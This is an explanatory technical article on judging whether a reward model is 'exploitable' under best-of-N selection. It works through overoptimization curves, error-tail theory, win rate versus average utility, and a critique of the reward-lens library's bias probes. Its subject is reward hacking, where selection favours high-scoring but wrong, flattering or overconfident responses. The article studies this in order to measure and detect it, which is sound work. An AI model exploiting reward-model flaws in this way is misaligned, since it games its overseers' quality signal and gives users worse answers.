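# When a diagnostic cutoff can justify calling a reward model exploitable

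## What does it mean to call a reward model exploitable under best-of-N?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score meant to represent its quality. Developers of large language models use reward models mainly to provide a training signal and to pick one response out of several. Because the score is only a proxy for quality, a procedure that pushes hard for high scores can end up with bad responses that score well. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. Measuring it directly requires independent judgements of quality, which are often expensive, so some software tools instead compute a number from the reward model's scores or internal activations, compare it with a cutoff, and report whether the reward model is exploitable. How much evidence such a report needs depends on exactly what it claims,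 and the word "exploitable" doesn't make that very clear.

Most reward models are trained on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then fits scores so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer. Adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so a score of 2.3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

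Best-of-N is the simplest way to use such scores. A language model (the policy) produces N responses to a prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score. N is called the budget, and the reward model's score is called the proxy score. The true utility is the quality we actually want, which we have to measure independently of the reward model, for example by checking whether an answer is correct.

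### Four answers to one question

Take an invented example. The prompt asks how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05. The policy produces four answers:

| Answer | Proxy score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "2 hours 55 minutes" | 0.2 | no |
| B: "2 hours 45 minutes", with a line of working | 0.9 | no |
| C: "2 hours 15 minutes", with a line of working | 1.6 | yes |
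| D: "3 hours 15 minutes", in confident numbered steps under a heading | 2.3 | no |

Now draw N of the four at random and keep the highest-scored one. Averaging over all possible draws gives this:

| N | Average proxy score | Chance the kept answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.13 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0% |

The proxy score rises at every step, even after correctness starts to fall. Correctness improves at N = 2, because the second draw gives C a chance to beat A or B, and then collapses as D appears in more of the draws.

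### The first careful measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern systematically for language models. Their obstacle was the price of human labels, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels (from 3 million to 3 billion parameters), optimized against the proxies, and kept track of the gold score. The proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N they fitted the curve

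$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over an unselected response, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output from what the policy normally produces. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. β lowers the curve, and it was smaller for larger proxy models. The researchers chose the formula using budgets up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on a new run up to N = 60,000.

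Calling a reward model "exploitable" could mean that best-of-N selects worse responses than it would with a smaller budget, or that it selects worse responses than random choice would. Under the formula, these are very different claims. R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero, the level of a randomly chosen response, at d = α/β. Because d grows so slowly with N, the values of N at these two points are very far apart. If the peak came at N = 100, the selected response would still beat a random one until N reached roughly 5 million, assuming the formula held that far.

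Gao and colleagues point out that their setup, which uses a gold reward model in place of people, leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Later work has replaced the gold model with checkable answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used an open reward model to pick among them. On GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

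The fall does not always occur, though. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 public reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. Of the 65 model-task combinations, one showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall, and three others got worse from the first extra sample. All four were on programming problems. The difference from the 2022 result is probably due in part to the sample budget, because 32 samples apply far less selection pressure than 60,000.

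### Six things the claim has to name

Gui and colleagues found that the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, when choosing among programs that four particular language models wrote for the MBPP+ programming problems, returns a correct program less often at N = 32 than at N = 2, by 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). This is a complete claim of exploitability because it specifies the reward model, the policy (here a mixture of four), the set of prompts, the range of N, the measure of true utility and the size of the loss. Changing any of these can change whether the reward model counts as exploitable.

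The result depends on the reward model. Thirteen reward models ranked the same programs, and for seven of them the share of correct programs was no lower in the top eighth of the ranking than in the whole pool. The result can also depend on how a single model's input is formatted. Gui and colleagues had the Tulu-3 8B reward model score a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They found no supported loss when the model received the question and answer in the usual chat format. When it received only the answer, presented as a user's message, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6 points by N = 256.

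The policy matters at least as much. The tail excess is the mean true utility of the highest-scored responses minus the mean over all responses. For Eurus on MBPP+, it was +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The loss between the peak and N = 32 was 1.1 points with Llama's programs and 17.8 points with Haiku's. Two developers, one using Llama and the other Haiku, could therefore test the same reward model on the same problems and correctly reach opposite conclusions. The strength of the policy also affects the shape of the curve when performance doesn't fall as N grows. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that best-of-N kept improving with N for a weak generator and levelled off early for a strong one.

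Among the five tasks, Eurus had a negative tail excess only on MBPP+. The other four covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following.

Calling a reward model "not exploitable" means only that it was not exploitable up to the largest N tested. Gui and colleagues prove that measurements up to a given N cannot rule out a fall at larger N. For any measured curve, another curve matches it as closely as desired up to that N and later falls back to the level of random choice.

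The choice of measure for true utility matters even among independent measures. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N is suboptimal when judged by average reward. When judged by win rate, meaning how often its response beats a competitor's, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that sample responses and then evaluate them. The two measures can disagree because a method that wins slightly on most prompts and loses badly on a few can have a high win rate but a low average reward.

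The remaining question is how large a loss must be to count. Gui and colleagues ran 16 controlled combinations of task, reward model and input format on mathematics problems. In 13 of them the measured curve peaked before the largest budget, so most of them would count as exploitable if any drop were enough. The 95% interval for the drop excluded zero in only one of those 13. A drop can also be statistically supported but unimportant, since a large enough test would confirm a loss of a tenth of a point, which few developers would act on.

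### A bias, a selected bias and a loss

Three claims often travel together under the word "exploitable".

The bias claim is that the reward model gives some feature of a response more credit than it deserves. This is probably true of every reward model in use. *One Bias After Another* (2026) addresses biases related to length, expressed uncertainty and position. OpenAI notes that reward models can also learn quirks of the labelling process, sycophancy and superficial style preferences.

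The selection claim is that best-of-N, at the budget in use, picks responses because of the bias. This requires the policy to produce such responses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) notes that best-of-N cannot steer towards textual artifacts that the base policy never generates, whatever score the reward model would give them. How often the policy produces such responses also matters. If one response in 1,000 has the flaw that the bias rewards, a pool of 16 contains at least one such response for about 1.6% of prompts, and a pool of 1,024 does for about 64%.

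The loss claim is that the selected responses are worse than those selected with a smaller budget, or worse than a random choice. Only this claim involves true utility. In practice, performance with Eurus peaked at N = 2 and then declined, while selecting with Starling-7B lowered performance from the start. On MBPP+, Starling-7B's choices at N = 32 were correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick.

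The train example shows how the bias claim can hold while the loss claim fails. Suppose D's answer deserves a score of 0.8 and its confident layout adds 1.5, for a total of 2.3. If the layout added only 0.7, the reward model would still be biased towards it, and D would still outscore B because of it. But D's total would be 1.5, just below C's 1.6, so C would win whenever it was in the draw. An audit for layout bias would find it, even though the chance of a correct answer would rise from 25% at N = 1 to 50%, 75% and then 100% at N = 4.

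The published results may include a real case of this. In *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, Nadaf (2026) reports that the reward model ArmoRM gives higher scores to confident wording and heavy formatting. Gui and colleagues included ArmoRM among the 13 models they tested and found no supported best-of-N loss for it on any of the five tasks. The evidence for the bias is thin, since Nadaf used only two pairs of responses for each feature and describes the effect sizes as directional. Still, the two findings are consistent, because the bias causes no best-of-N loss if confident, well-formatted answers are also correct a little more often, or if the policy formats all its answers alike.

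### Selection is not reinforcement learning

The other main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty on KL divergence to keep the new policy close to the old one. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and only chooses among its responses. If the original policy would produce a response once in a billion tries, that response will almost never be among the 32 samples in best-of-32, but reinforcement learning can make it common through many small updates, each starting from the last.

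Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which response is selected. In reinforcement learning, gains in score are traded off against the KL penalty, so the size of the gaps between scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the scores over a policy's responses correlated strongly with how much training improved the reward, while the reward model's accuracy alone might not.

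Results in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a reward model can be good for best-of-N selection and still be a poor training signal. Across 113 reward models, scores on the paper's benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results under best-of-16. The paper then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Benchmark scores separated the poor reward models from the rest, but those from middling to good gave about the same training results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even for reward models at the top of the benchmark.

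Some evidence suggests more carry-over from best-of-N to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to have the same effect, but the two looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain grew with the amount of preference data in the same way under best-of-N and under an idealized version of reinforcement learning. That version only reweights samples from the original policy, and the paper leaves tests with real policy training to future work. A measured loss under best-of-N is a reason to worry about reinforcement learning against the same reward model, but finding no loss at N = 32 is only weak reassurance.

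### From a number to a verdict

With the six parts in place, the claim becomes something one can check. Fix the reward model, the policy, the prompts and the measure of true utility, and let V(N) be the average true utility of the response that best-of-N returns. The reward model is exploitable up to a budget K, for a loss of size δ, if some N no larger than K satisfies

$$\max_{m<N} V(m) - V(N) \ge \delta$$

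Setting m = 1 instead of taking the maximum gives the stricter claim that selection is worse than random choice.

Most diagnostic tools compute a diagnostic statistic T rather than V(N). T is a number calculated from the reward model's scores or activations and offered as evidence about its flaws. A cutoff c is the value of T at which the report changes, and the verdict is the resulting categorical statement, such as "exploitable". In Nadaf's library, for example, one function measures the cosine between two reward terms' directions inside the model and labels the pair "aligned" above 0.5 and "in-conflict" below −0.3. Another attaches a "hacking-risk flag" to concepts, such as length or sycophancy, that line up well with the direction that determines the score. Nadaf also proposes a monitor that would raise an alarm during training once a statistic passes a threshold.

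The inference to test is from "T is above c" to "this model is exploitable". A cosine between two directions inside a reward model involves no policy, budget or measure of true utility, but the inequality above needs all three. At best, such a cosine is direct evidence for the bias claim, whereas calling the model exploitable is a loss claim. An empirical regularity could connect the two: among reward models of a certain sort, put to a certain use, most of those with T above c have the loss and most of those below it do not.

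## What decides whether a larger N makes the selected answers worse?

Raising N only makes best-of-N return a response from nearer the top of the score ranking. Whether the answers get better or worse therefore depends on how true utility changes near the top of that ranking.

### From scores to ranks

For a given prompt, each response the policy might give has a quantile u, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. Q(u) is the mean true utility of the responses at quantile u.

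Best-of-N keeps whichever of its N draws has the highest quantile. A single draw lands at or below u with probability u, so all N draws land there with probability u^N. This is the probability that the winner's quantile is at most u, and differentiating it gives the winner's density, N u^(N−1). The average true utility of the winner is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The integral runs over every quantile from the lowest score (u = 0) to the highest (u = 1), weighting each by N u^(N−1). At N = 1 all quantiles have equal weight, so V(1) is the true utility of a randomly chosen response. As N grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. For a set of prompts, the same formula applies with Q averaged over the prompts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) based its analysis on the density N u^(N−1), and Gui and colleagues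 built on it.

There is also a version for a finite pool. If K responses are sorted from lowest score to highest, the response in place j has the highest score in a random draw of N with probability $\binom{j-1}{N-1}/\binom{K}{N}$. In the train example, the only correct answer, C, is third of four, so at N = 2 it is selected with probability 2/6, which is the 33% in the earlier table. Labelling every response in one pool of K is therefore enough to compute V(N) for every N up to K.

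The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so a diagnostic statistic that changes when their scale is stretched reflects something that doesn't affect best-of-N.

The weight also shows that the top of the ranking matters most when N is large. The winner comes from the top 1/N of the ranking with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for all but the smallest N. At N = 100, the winner therefore comes from the best-scoring 1% of responses about 63% of the time.

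### A defect in the top 1%

Imagine a reward model for which Q(u) = u, so that responses at the 30th percentile of the scores are correct 30% of the time, and those at the 90th percentile 90% of the time. A second reward model is the same except that its top 1% of responses are always wrong. The formula gives:

| N | Selections from the top 1% | Correct, no defect | Correct, with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
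| 1 | 1% | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 8% | 88.9% | 81.2% |
| 64 | 47% | 98.5% | 51.2% |
| 256 | 92% | 99.6% | 7.5% |

The second column is 1 − 0.99^N, the chance that at least one of the N draws falls in the top 1%. The defect matters only when the selected answer comes from that top 1%, so this chance limits the damage. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two Q curves differ only in the top share δ of the ranking, their values of V(N) differ by at most the range of true utility multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^N.

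At N = 1 the defect lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which a benchmark that averages over ordinary responses could easily miss. At N = 64 it lowers accuracy by 47 points. Accuracy peaks surprisingly early, at N = 9 and 10 (tied at 81.4%), when fewer than a tenth of selections come from the bad region. By then, increasing N yields little further improvement from the rest of the ranking, so a small amount of damage cancels it. From N = 69 onwards, the selected answer is correct less often than a random one.

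Khalaf and colleagues built a similar defect into a proxy reward for real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and set the proxy score equal to the true reward, except in the top few percent, where they reversed the relationship. As N grew, the true reward from best-of-N rose and then fell. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a method that does not always pick the highest-scoring response earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50.

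### How many times can performance turn?

The effect of a single extra sample has its own formula, also from Gui and colleagues:

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

An extra sample changes the selected answer only if it scores higher than the current best. When it does, the result changes by the difference in Q between the two samples' quantiles. The factor u^N(1 − u) is the probability that u lies between those quantiles, with the first N draws all below u and the new one above it. This factor is never negative, so V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere.

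The same formula implies that V can't have more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer, because averaging can smooth a turn away. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has a single peak too, so it is safe to stop at the first budget where another sample no longer helps.

Khalaf and colleagues call the budget at the peak the hacking threshold, and they find it by setting the derivative of V to zero:

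$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

In the example with the bad top 1%, the solution is N ≈ 9.5, which explains the tie between 9 and 10. Solving the equation requires Q, and therefore labels for true utility.

They also describe four scenarios, according to the slope of Q at the two ends of the ranking:

| Scenario | Q among the lowest scores | Q among the highest scores | V as N grows |
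|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls | falls |

The table is useful but incomplete. Khalaf and colleagues state that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, Q(u) = u − u⁵ + 0.5u⁵⁰ stays between 0 and 1, but V rises to 0.40 at N = 3, falls to 0.30 at N = 20 and then rises towards 0.50. Their proof uses a theorem about sign changes that requires a fixed function, but they apply it to one that changes with N. The table can also be wrong when Q has only one turning point. If Q rises only among the very lowest scores, V falls from N = 1, but the table would class this as reward hacking.

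Curves with several turns could well occur in practice. Gui and colleagues point out that a set of prompts may contain an easy group and a hard group whose Q curves peak in different places, and their average can turn more than once. A developer who sees V decline between N = 4 and N = 16 can't conclude from the theory that N = 64 will be even worse.

### Why would the highest-scored answers be bad?

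In the simplest model, the proxy score is true utility plus an independent random error. A very high score can then come from a very good response or a very large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, with true utility 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer needs an error of 7 to score 8, and a wrong answer needs an error of 8. If errors follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with standard deviation 1, an error of 7 is about 1,800 times as likely as an error of 8, so an answer with that score is almost certainly correct. For a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, it is only 1.7 times as likely. The table shows how the chance of a correct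 answer changes with the score (all three distributions have scale 1):

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when true utility is bounded. With Gaussian error, V keeps rising towards the best possible value, though the last gains need enormous budgets. With Laplace error, V rises to a plateau above the average. With heavy-tailed error, V returns to the average because an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, so if any budget beats random choice, V must peak and then fall.

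The peak can come at a small budget. For the half-correct example with Student-t error, they calculate that the best budget is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors lowers these peaks but barely changes the budgets at which they occur.

*When is Goodhart Catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023), a blog post, set out an older result about heavy tails, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved it in full. The result applies when only responses with a proxy score above a threshold are kept and that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the remaining responses returns to the average over all responses. If the error has a light enough tail and true utility has no upper limit, this average true utility grows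 without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the reward model Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and a smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, but noted that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

In tests by Gui and colleagues, a Starling-7B reward model was among those that selected worse programs, on average, than random choice would. Error that is independent of true utility can't cause this, whatever the shape of its distribution. A response with higher true utility would always have at least as good a chance of winning, so the average winner couldn't be worse than the average response. Starling's errors on those programs must therefore depend on whether the program is correct. Kwa and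 colleagues tested Starling on chat text instead of code, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a reassuring histogram of scores doesn't rule out a loss.

### Larger errors for worse answers

Suppose half the answers are correct and scores are Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time, so the reward model looks mediocre but useful. Best-of-2 improves accuracy from 50% to 59%.

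At the top of the ranking, however, wrong answers outnumber correct ones. About 2.3% of correct answers score above 3, compared with 6.7% of wrong ones. Above 4, the figures are 0.13% and 2.3%, or 17 wrong answers for every correct one. The ratio keeps rising with the score, so the accuracy of the selected answers goes to zero as N grows.

Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is Gaussian and its spread is largest at a single level of true utility, the selected responses converge to that level as N grows, however bad it is. A Gaussian density falls with the square of the distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations, so a larger standard deviation raises the probability of a very high score more than any fixed advantage in the mean does. In their simulations, one reward model that ranked 83% of pairs correctly still had a supported decline.

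Making a reward model more accurate on good responses can make selection worse in the same way. In an example from a comment under Thomas and Kwa's post, true utility is normally distributed, and the score is exactly right for unusually good or bad responses but noisy for middling ones. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses. The average true utility of the selected responses levels off at 1 (the comment's guess was 0), whereas it would grow without limit if every response had the same noise.

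Some indirect evidence bears on how common this is in real reward models. Yu and colleagues suspected that reward models make their worst errors on responses unlike those the policy usually gives. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a response was. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward model's score raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1% on school arithmetic, and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the hard reasoning tasks. On the reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most familiar response raised accuracy further, to 22.1%. These results fit the idea that the damaging errors are concentrated in responses that can be identified as unfamiliar, but they don't show that the spread of those errors follows the Gaussian model above.

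### Average utility or win rate?

So far V(N) has been an average, but a developer might care about a different measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block judge best-of-N by its win rate against a fresh response from the policy, counting ties as half a win. They argue that average utility may mean little because people usually supply comparisons rather than numerical utilities.

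Let ε be the rate at which the reward model and the truth disagree about which of two random responses is better. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the policy does, since the weight N u^(N−1) never exceeds N. Disagreements can therefore lower the win rate by at most about Nε. If ε is 1%, the loss at N = 10 is at most about 10 percentage points, but at N = 100 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing.

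Despite this cost, a larger N gives best-of-N a better chance of finding a response as good as those of some stronger policy. The near-optimal win rate mentioned earlier depends on choosing N to balance this benefit against the cost. Average utility has no such guarantee. Sriraman and Block construct cases where ε is arbitrarily small but the loss in average utility is arbitrarily large, because the reward model is wrong about a few responses with extreme true utility.

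A small change to the earlier example shows how the choice of criterion can reverse the verdict. Suppose the top 1% of responses by score are disasters with a true utility of −100, while the rest range evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model ranks them perfectly. Going from N = 1 to N = 4 lowers average utility from −0.5 to −3.2, but raises the win rate from 50% to 77%, because 96% of selections avoid the disasters and are better than before. At N = 4, the reward model is therefore exploitable by average utility, even in the strict sense of doing worse than random choice, but clearly successful by win rate. At N = 256, the win rate is only 8%, so the criteria agree again.

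The average seems a better measure than win rate for a medical or coding assistant that could do serious harm, provided someone can put reasonable numbers on the harm. For two drafts of a poem, win rate is probably all that anyone can measure.

When answers are either correct or incorrect, accuracy and win rate always move in the same direction. The win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy over a random response. A 6-point fall in accuracy therefore becomes a 3-point fall in win rate, so a minimum loss chosen for one measure doesn't apply unchanged to the other.

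Win rate also falls if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score, with M fixed in advance. Increasing N then makes the cutoff for the top 1/M more precise without making the selection stricter. In the example where the top 1% are always wrong, M = 10 gives an accuracy that approaches 85% as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N peaks at 81% and then collapses. The developer still has to choose M, and a good choice depends on where Q starts to fall.

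### What a diagnostic has to detect

In best-of-N sampling, the effect of a larger N depends on how true utility varies with score rank in roughly the top 1/N of the policy's responses. When answers are either correct or incorrect, this depends on how common a given high score is among correct answers, divided by how common it is among wrong ones. Answers with that score are correct more often than average if the ratio is above 1, and less often if it is below 1.

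Calculating this ratio requires labels as well as scores. In the top-1% example, each response could get the same score from both reward models if they were used on tasks with different correct answers. Any statistic computed from the scores alone would then be the same for both, although one reaches 99.6% accuracy at N = 256 and the other 7.5%.

A statistic computed only from a reward model's weights has the same value for every policy. Eurus's tail excess was positive on Llama's programs and negative on Haiku's, so a verdict based on such a statistic can't be right about Eurus unless it names the policy. Activations on the policy's own responses could reflect the difference between policies, but like the weights, they contain no independent measure of correctness. Either kind of diagnostic would have to rely on an empirical regularity of the kind described earlier. Gui and colleagues instead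 use labels to measure the tail excess directly.

Labels on a small pool of responses reveal little about selection at a much larger N. Suppose the 0.03% of responses that the reward model ranks highest for each prompt are always wrong. At N = 32, this affects about 1% of selections, too few to distinguish from noise in a test on 500 prompts. At N = 10,000, it affects 95%. Testing more prompts would reveal the 1% effect but wouldn't show what happens at N = 10,000, because each prompt has its own ranking and 32 responses provide little information about the top 0.03% of it.

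Fitting a distribution to the errors doesn't remove the limit either. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with Student-t error and 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. They also prove that V eventually returns to the average if any share of heavy-tailed error, however small, is mixed into Gaussian error. A small enough share would not be visible in the pool.

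Testing a larger N directly takes more samples but not necessarily more labels. To measure V(1,000), a developer can draw 1,000 responses per prompt and label only the selected one. Without this test, the developer has to assume something about a part of the ranking that nobody has sampled.

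## What do current diagnostics measure, and how reliably?

A diagnostic statistic can predict best-of-N losses only if it measures something stable about the reward model. If new test prompts or another equally reasonable analysis would give a very different number, the choice of cutoff hardly matters. Nadaf's reward-lens library, published in April 2026, is worth examining closely because it contains several kinds of diagnostic, and the accompanying paper gives their formulas, default cutoffs and many of their weaknesses.

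### Projecting onto the reward direction

As a language model reads a text, it keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Most reward models compute the score from the last token's vector after the final layer, h:

$$r = w_r^\top h + b$$

The fixed vector w_r is the reward direction, and only the part of h along it affects the score. Nadaf applies the same formula to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a provisional score at each depth. For a better and a worse response to the same prompt, the library finds the layer where the gap between the provisional scores first reaches half its final size. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork" below), this happened about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more between response pairs. These depths describe how a model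 arrives at its scores and aren't evidence of a flaw, since a perfect reward model would also reach half its final gap at some layer.

Concept alignment comes closer to measuring a flaw. The library collects vectors for texts that show a concept, such as confidence, and for matching texts that don't. It uses the average difference between them as the concept's direction, then computes the cosine between that direction and w_r. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. On Skywork, the six default concepts had cosines between 0.245 and 0.340.

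Confidence had a cosine of 0.261 and hedging 0.245, even though the two are close to opposites and a reward model that favours one should presumably disfavour the other. A likely explanation is that the example texts for every concept had something else in common, such as being better written, and that all six directions partly reflect it.

The library also adds multiples of each concept vector to the model's state and records how the score changes. By default, it adds the vector at the last layer, where only a normalization step and the formula above remain. Almost any vector would produce a nearly straight line there, with a slope equal to its cosine times a constant. The published numbers fit this, since dividing slope by cosine gives between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts. Nadaf takes the straight lines on Skywork as a strong signal that the model represents the concept linearly, but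 this test adds almost nothing to the cosine measurement.

ArmoRM's largest cosine was only 0.080, which could mean that ArmoRM is less sensitive to these concepts. It could equally mean that the library uses a poor approximation of ArmoRM's direction, because ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, while the library takes the plain average of their directions.

### Bias probes with one to three pairs

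The library's "hacking detector" tests for biases more directly. Each probe is a pair of responses meant to differ in one feature, for example the same content at normal length and at three or four times that length. The detector subtracts the neutral response's score from the biased one's and summarizes the differences as Cohen's d, their mean divided by their standard deviation. A positive d means that the model rewards the biased version. Nadaf reports these values:

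| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The infinite values come from dividing by zero, because a single difference has no spread. The very large finite values have a similar cause. Suppose the biased response scores higher by 1.0 in one pair and by 1.2 in another. The mean difference is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so d is about 7.8, far above the 0.8 conventionally considered a large effect. Yet the 95% interval for the mean difference is 1.1 ± 12.7 × 0.1, or about −0.17 to 2.37, so the data don't rule out an average bias of zero. The multiplier is 12.7, rather than the roughly 2 used for large samples, because two values give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation.

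Large values of d are also common when there is no bias. If score differences are normally distributed around zero, two pairs give an absolute d above 0.8 in 46% of samples and above 2 in 22%. With 30 pairs, an absolute d above 0.8 occurs less than once in 5,000 samples. Only one of the eight finite values in the table, ArmoRM's −11.92 for sycophancy, is even borderline by a t-test. Its p-value is about 0.04 or 0.05, depending on which standard deviation formula the library uses.

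Nadaf advises users to supply at least 30 pairs per bias, with bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from resampling the data many times. The extra pairs matter most. With only two pairs, whose differences are 1.0 and 1.2, resampling can only produce means of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so a bootstrap interval would run from 1.0 to 1.2 and make the bias look firmly established.

Larger probe sets are feasible. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, or about 93 per pattern, and found severe failures on particular subcategories across eight reward models. *One Bias After Another* measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. Skywork's negative values for all three would make it an exception, but two or three pairs are too few to establish that.

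The pairs also have to isolate the bias. The sycophancy probe compares a response that honestly corrects a false claim with one that flatters the user by agreeing with it. A reward model that penalizes false statements but is indifferent to flattery would still get a strongly negative d.

Even with more and better pairs, d wouldn't measure how much the bias matters. Score differences of 0.010 and 0.012 give the same d of 7.8 as differences of 1.0 and 1.2. On Skywork, where the better and worse responses in the test pairs differed by 4.5 to 9.4 points on average, a consistent bonus of 0.01 would change almost no selections. A bonus that averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 4 has a d of only 0.5 but could change many more. The effect on best-of-N depends on the size of the bonus compared with the spread of scores among the policy's responses to the same prompt, and d doesn't include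 that spread.

Verdicts in raw points have the opposite problem. An example in Nadaf's documentation for the library labels a 0.12-point bonus for confident wording "moderate". That bonus would exceed the average gap between better and worse responses on ArmoRM, which was between 0.02 and 0.10 points, but it would be negligible on Skywork.

### Attribution and causal effect

Each layer adds to the vector, so a score is roughly the sum of contributions from the network's components. The library calculates these contributions using a method called component attribution. It also offers activation patching, which replaces a component's output on the better response with its output on the worse response and measures how much the score changes.

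Nadaf compared the two methods across 64 components, using one pair of responses each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. If components with large contributions also had large causal effects, the rank correlation would be close to 1. It averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. The documentation describes the correlations as "negative to zero, never positive", which is true of these averages, but two of the six individual correlations were positive.

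On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP (a block that processes each token separately) had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a late component but not an early one.

The last MLP's output goes straight to the normalization step and the reward head, so swapping it should change the score by about as much as its contributions differ between the two responses. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component can compensate for the swap. The library's handling of length is a likelier explanation. The library swaps activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter text, but the score comes from the better response's last token. If the worse response is shorter, the patch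 never reaches that token, so patching the last MLP can't change the score. Patching an early layer still can, because later layers carry the change forward to the last token. This would produce the reported pattern even if the attributions were accurate.

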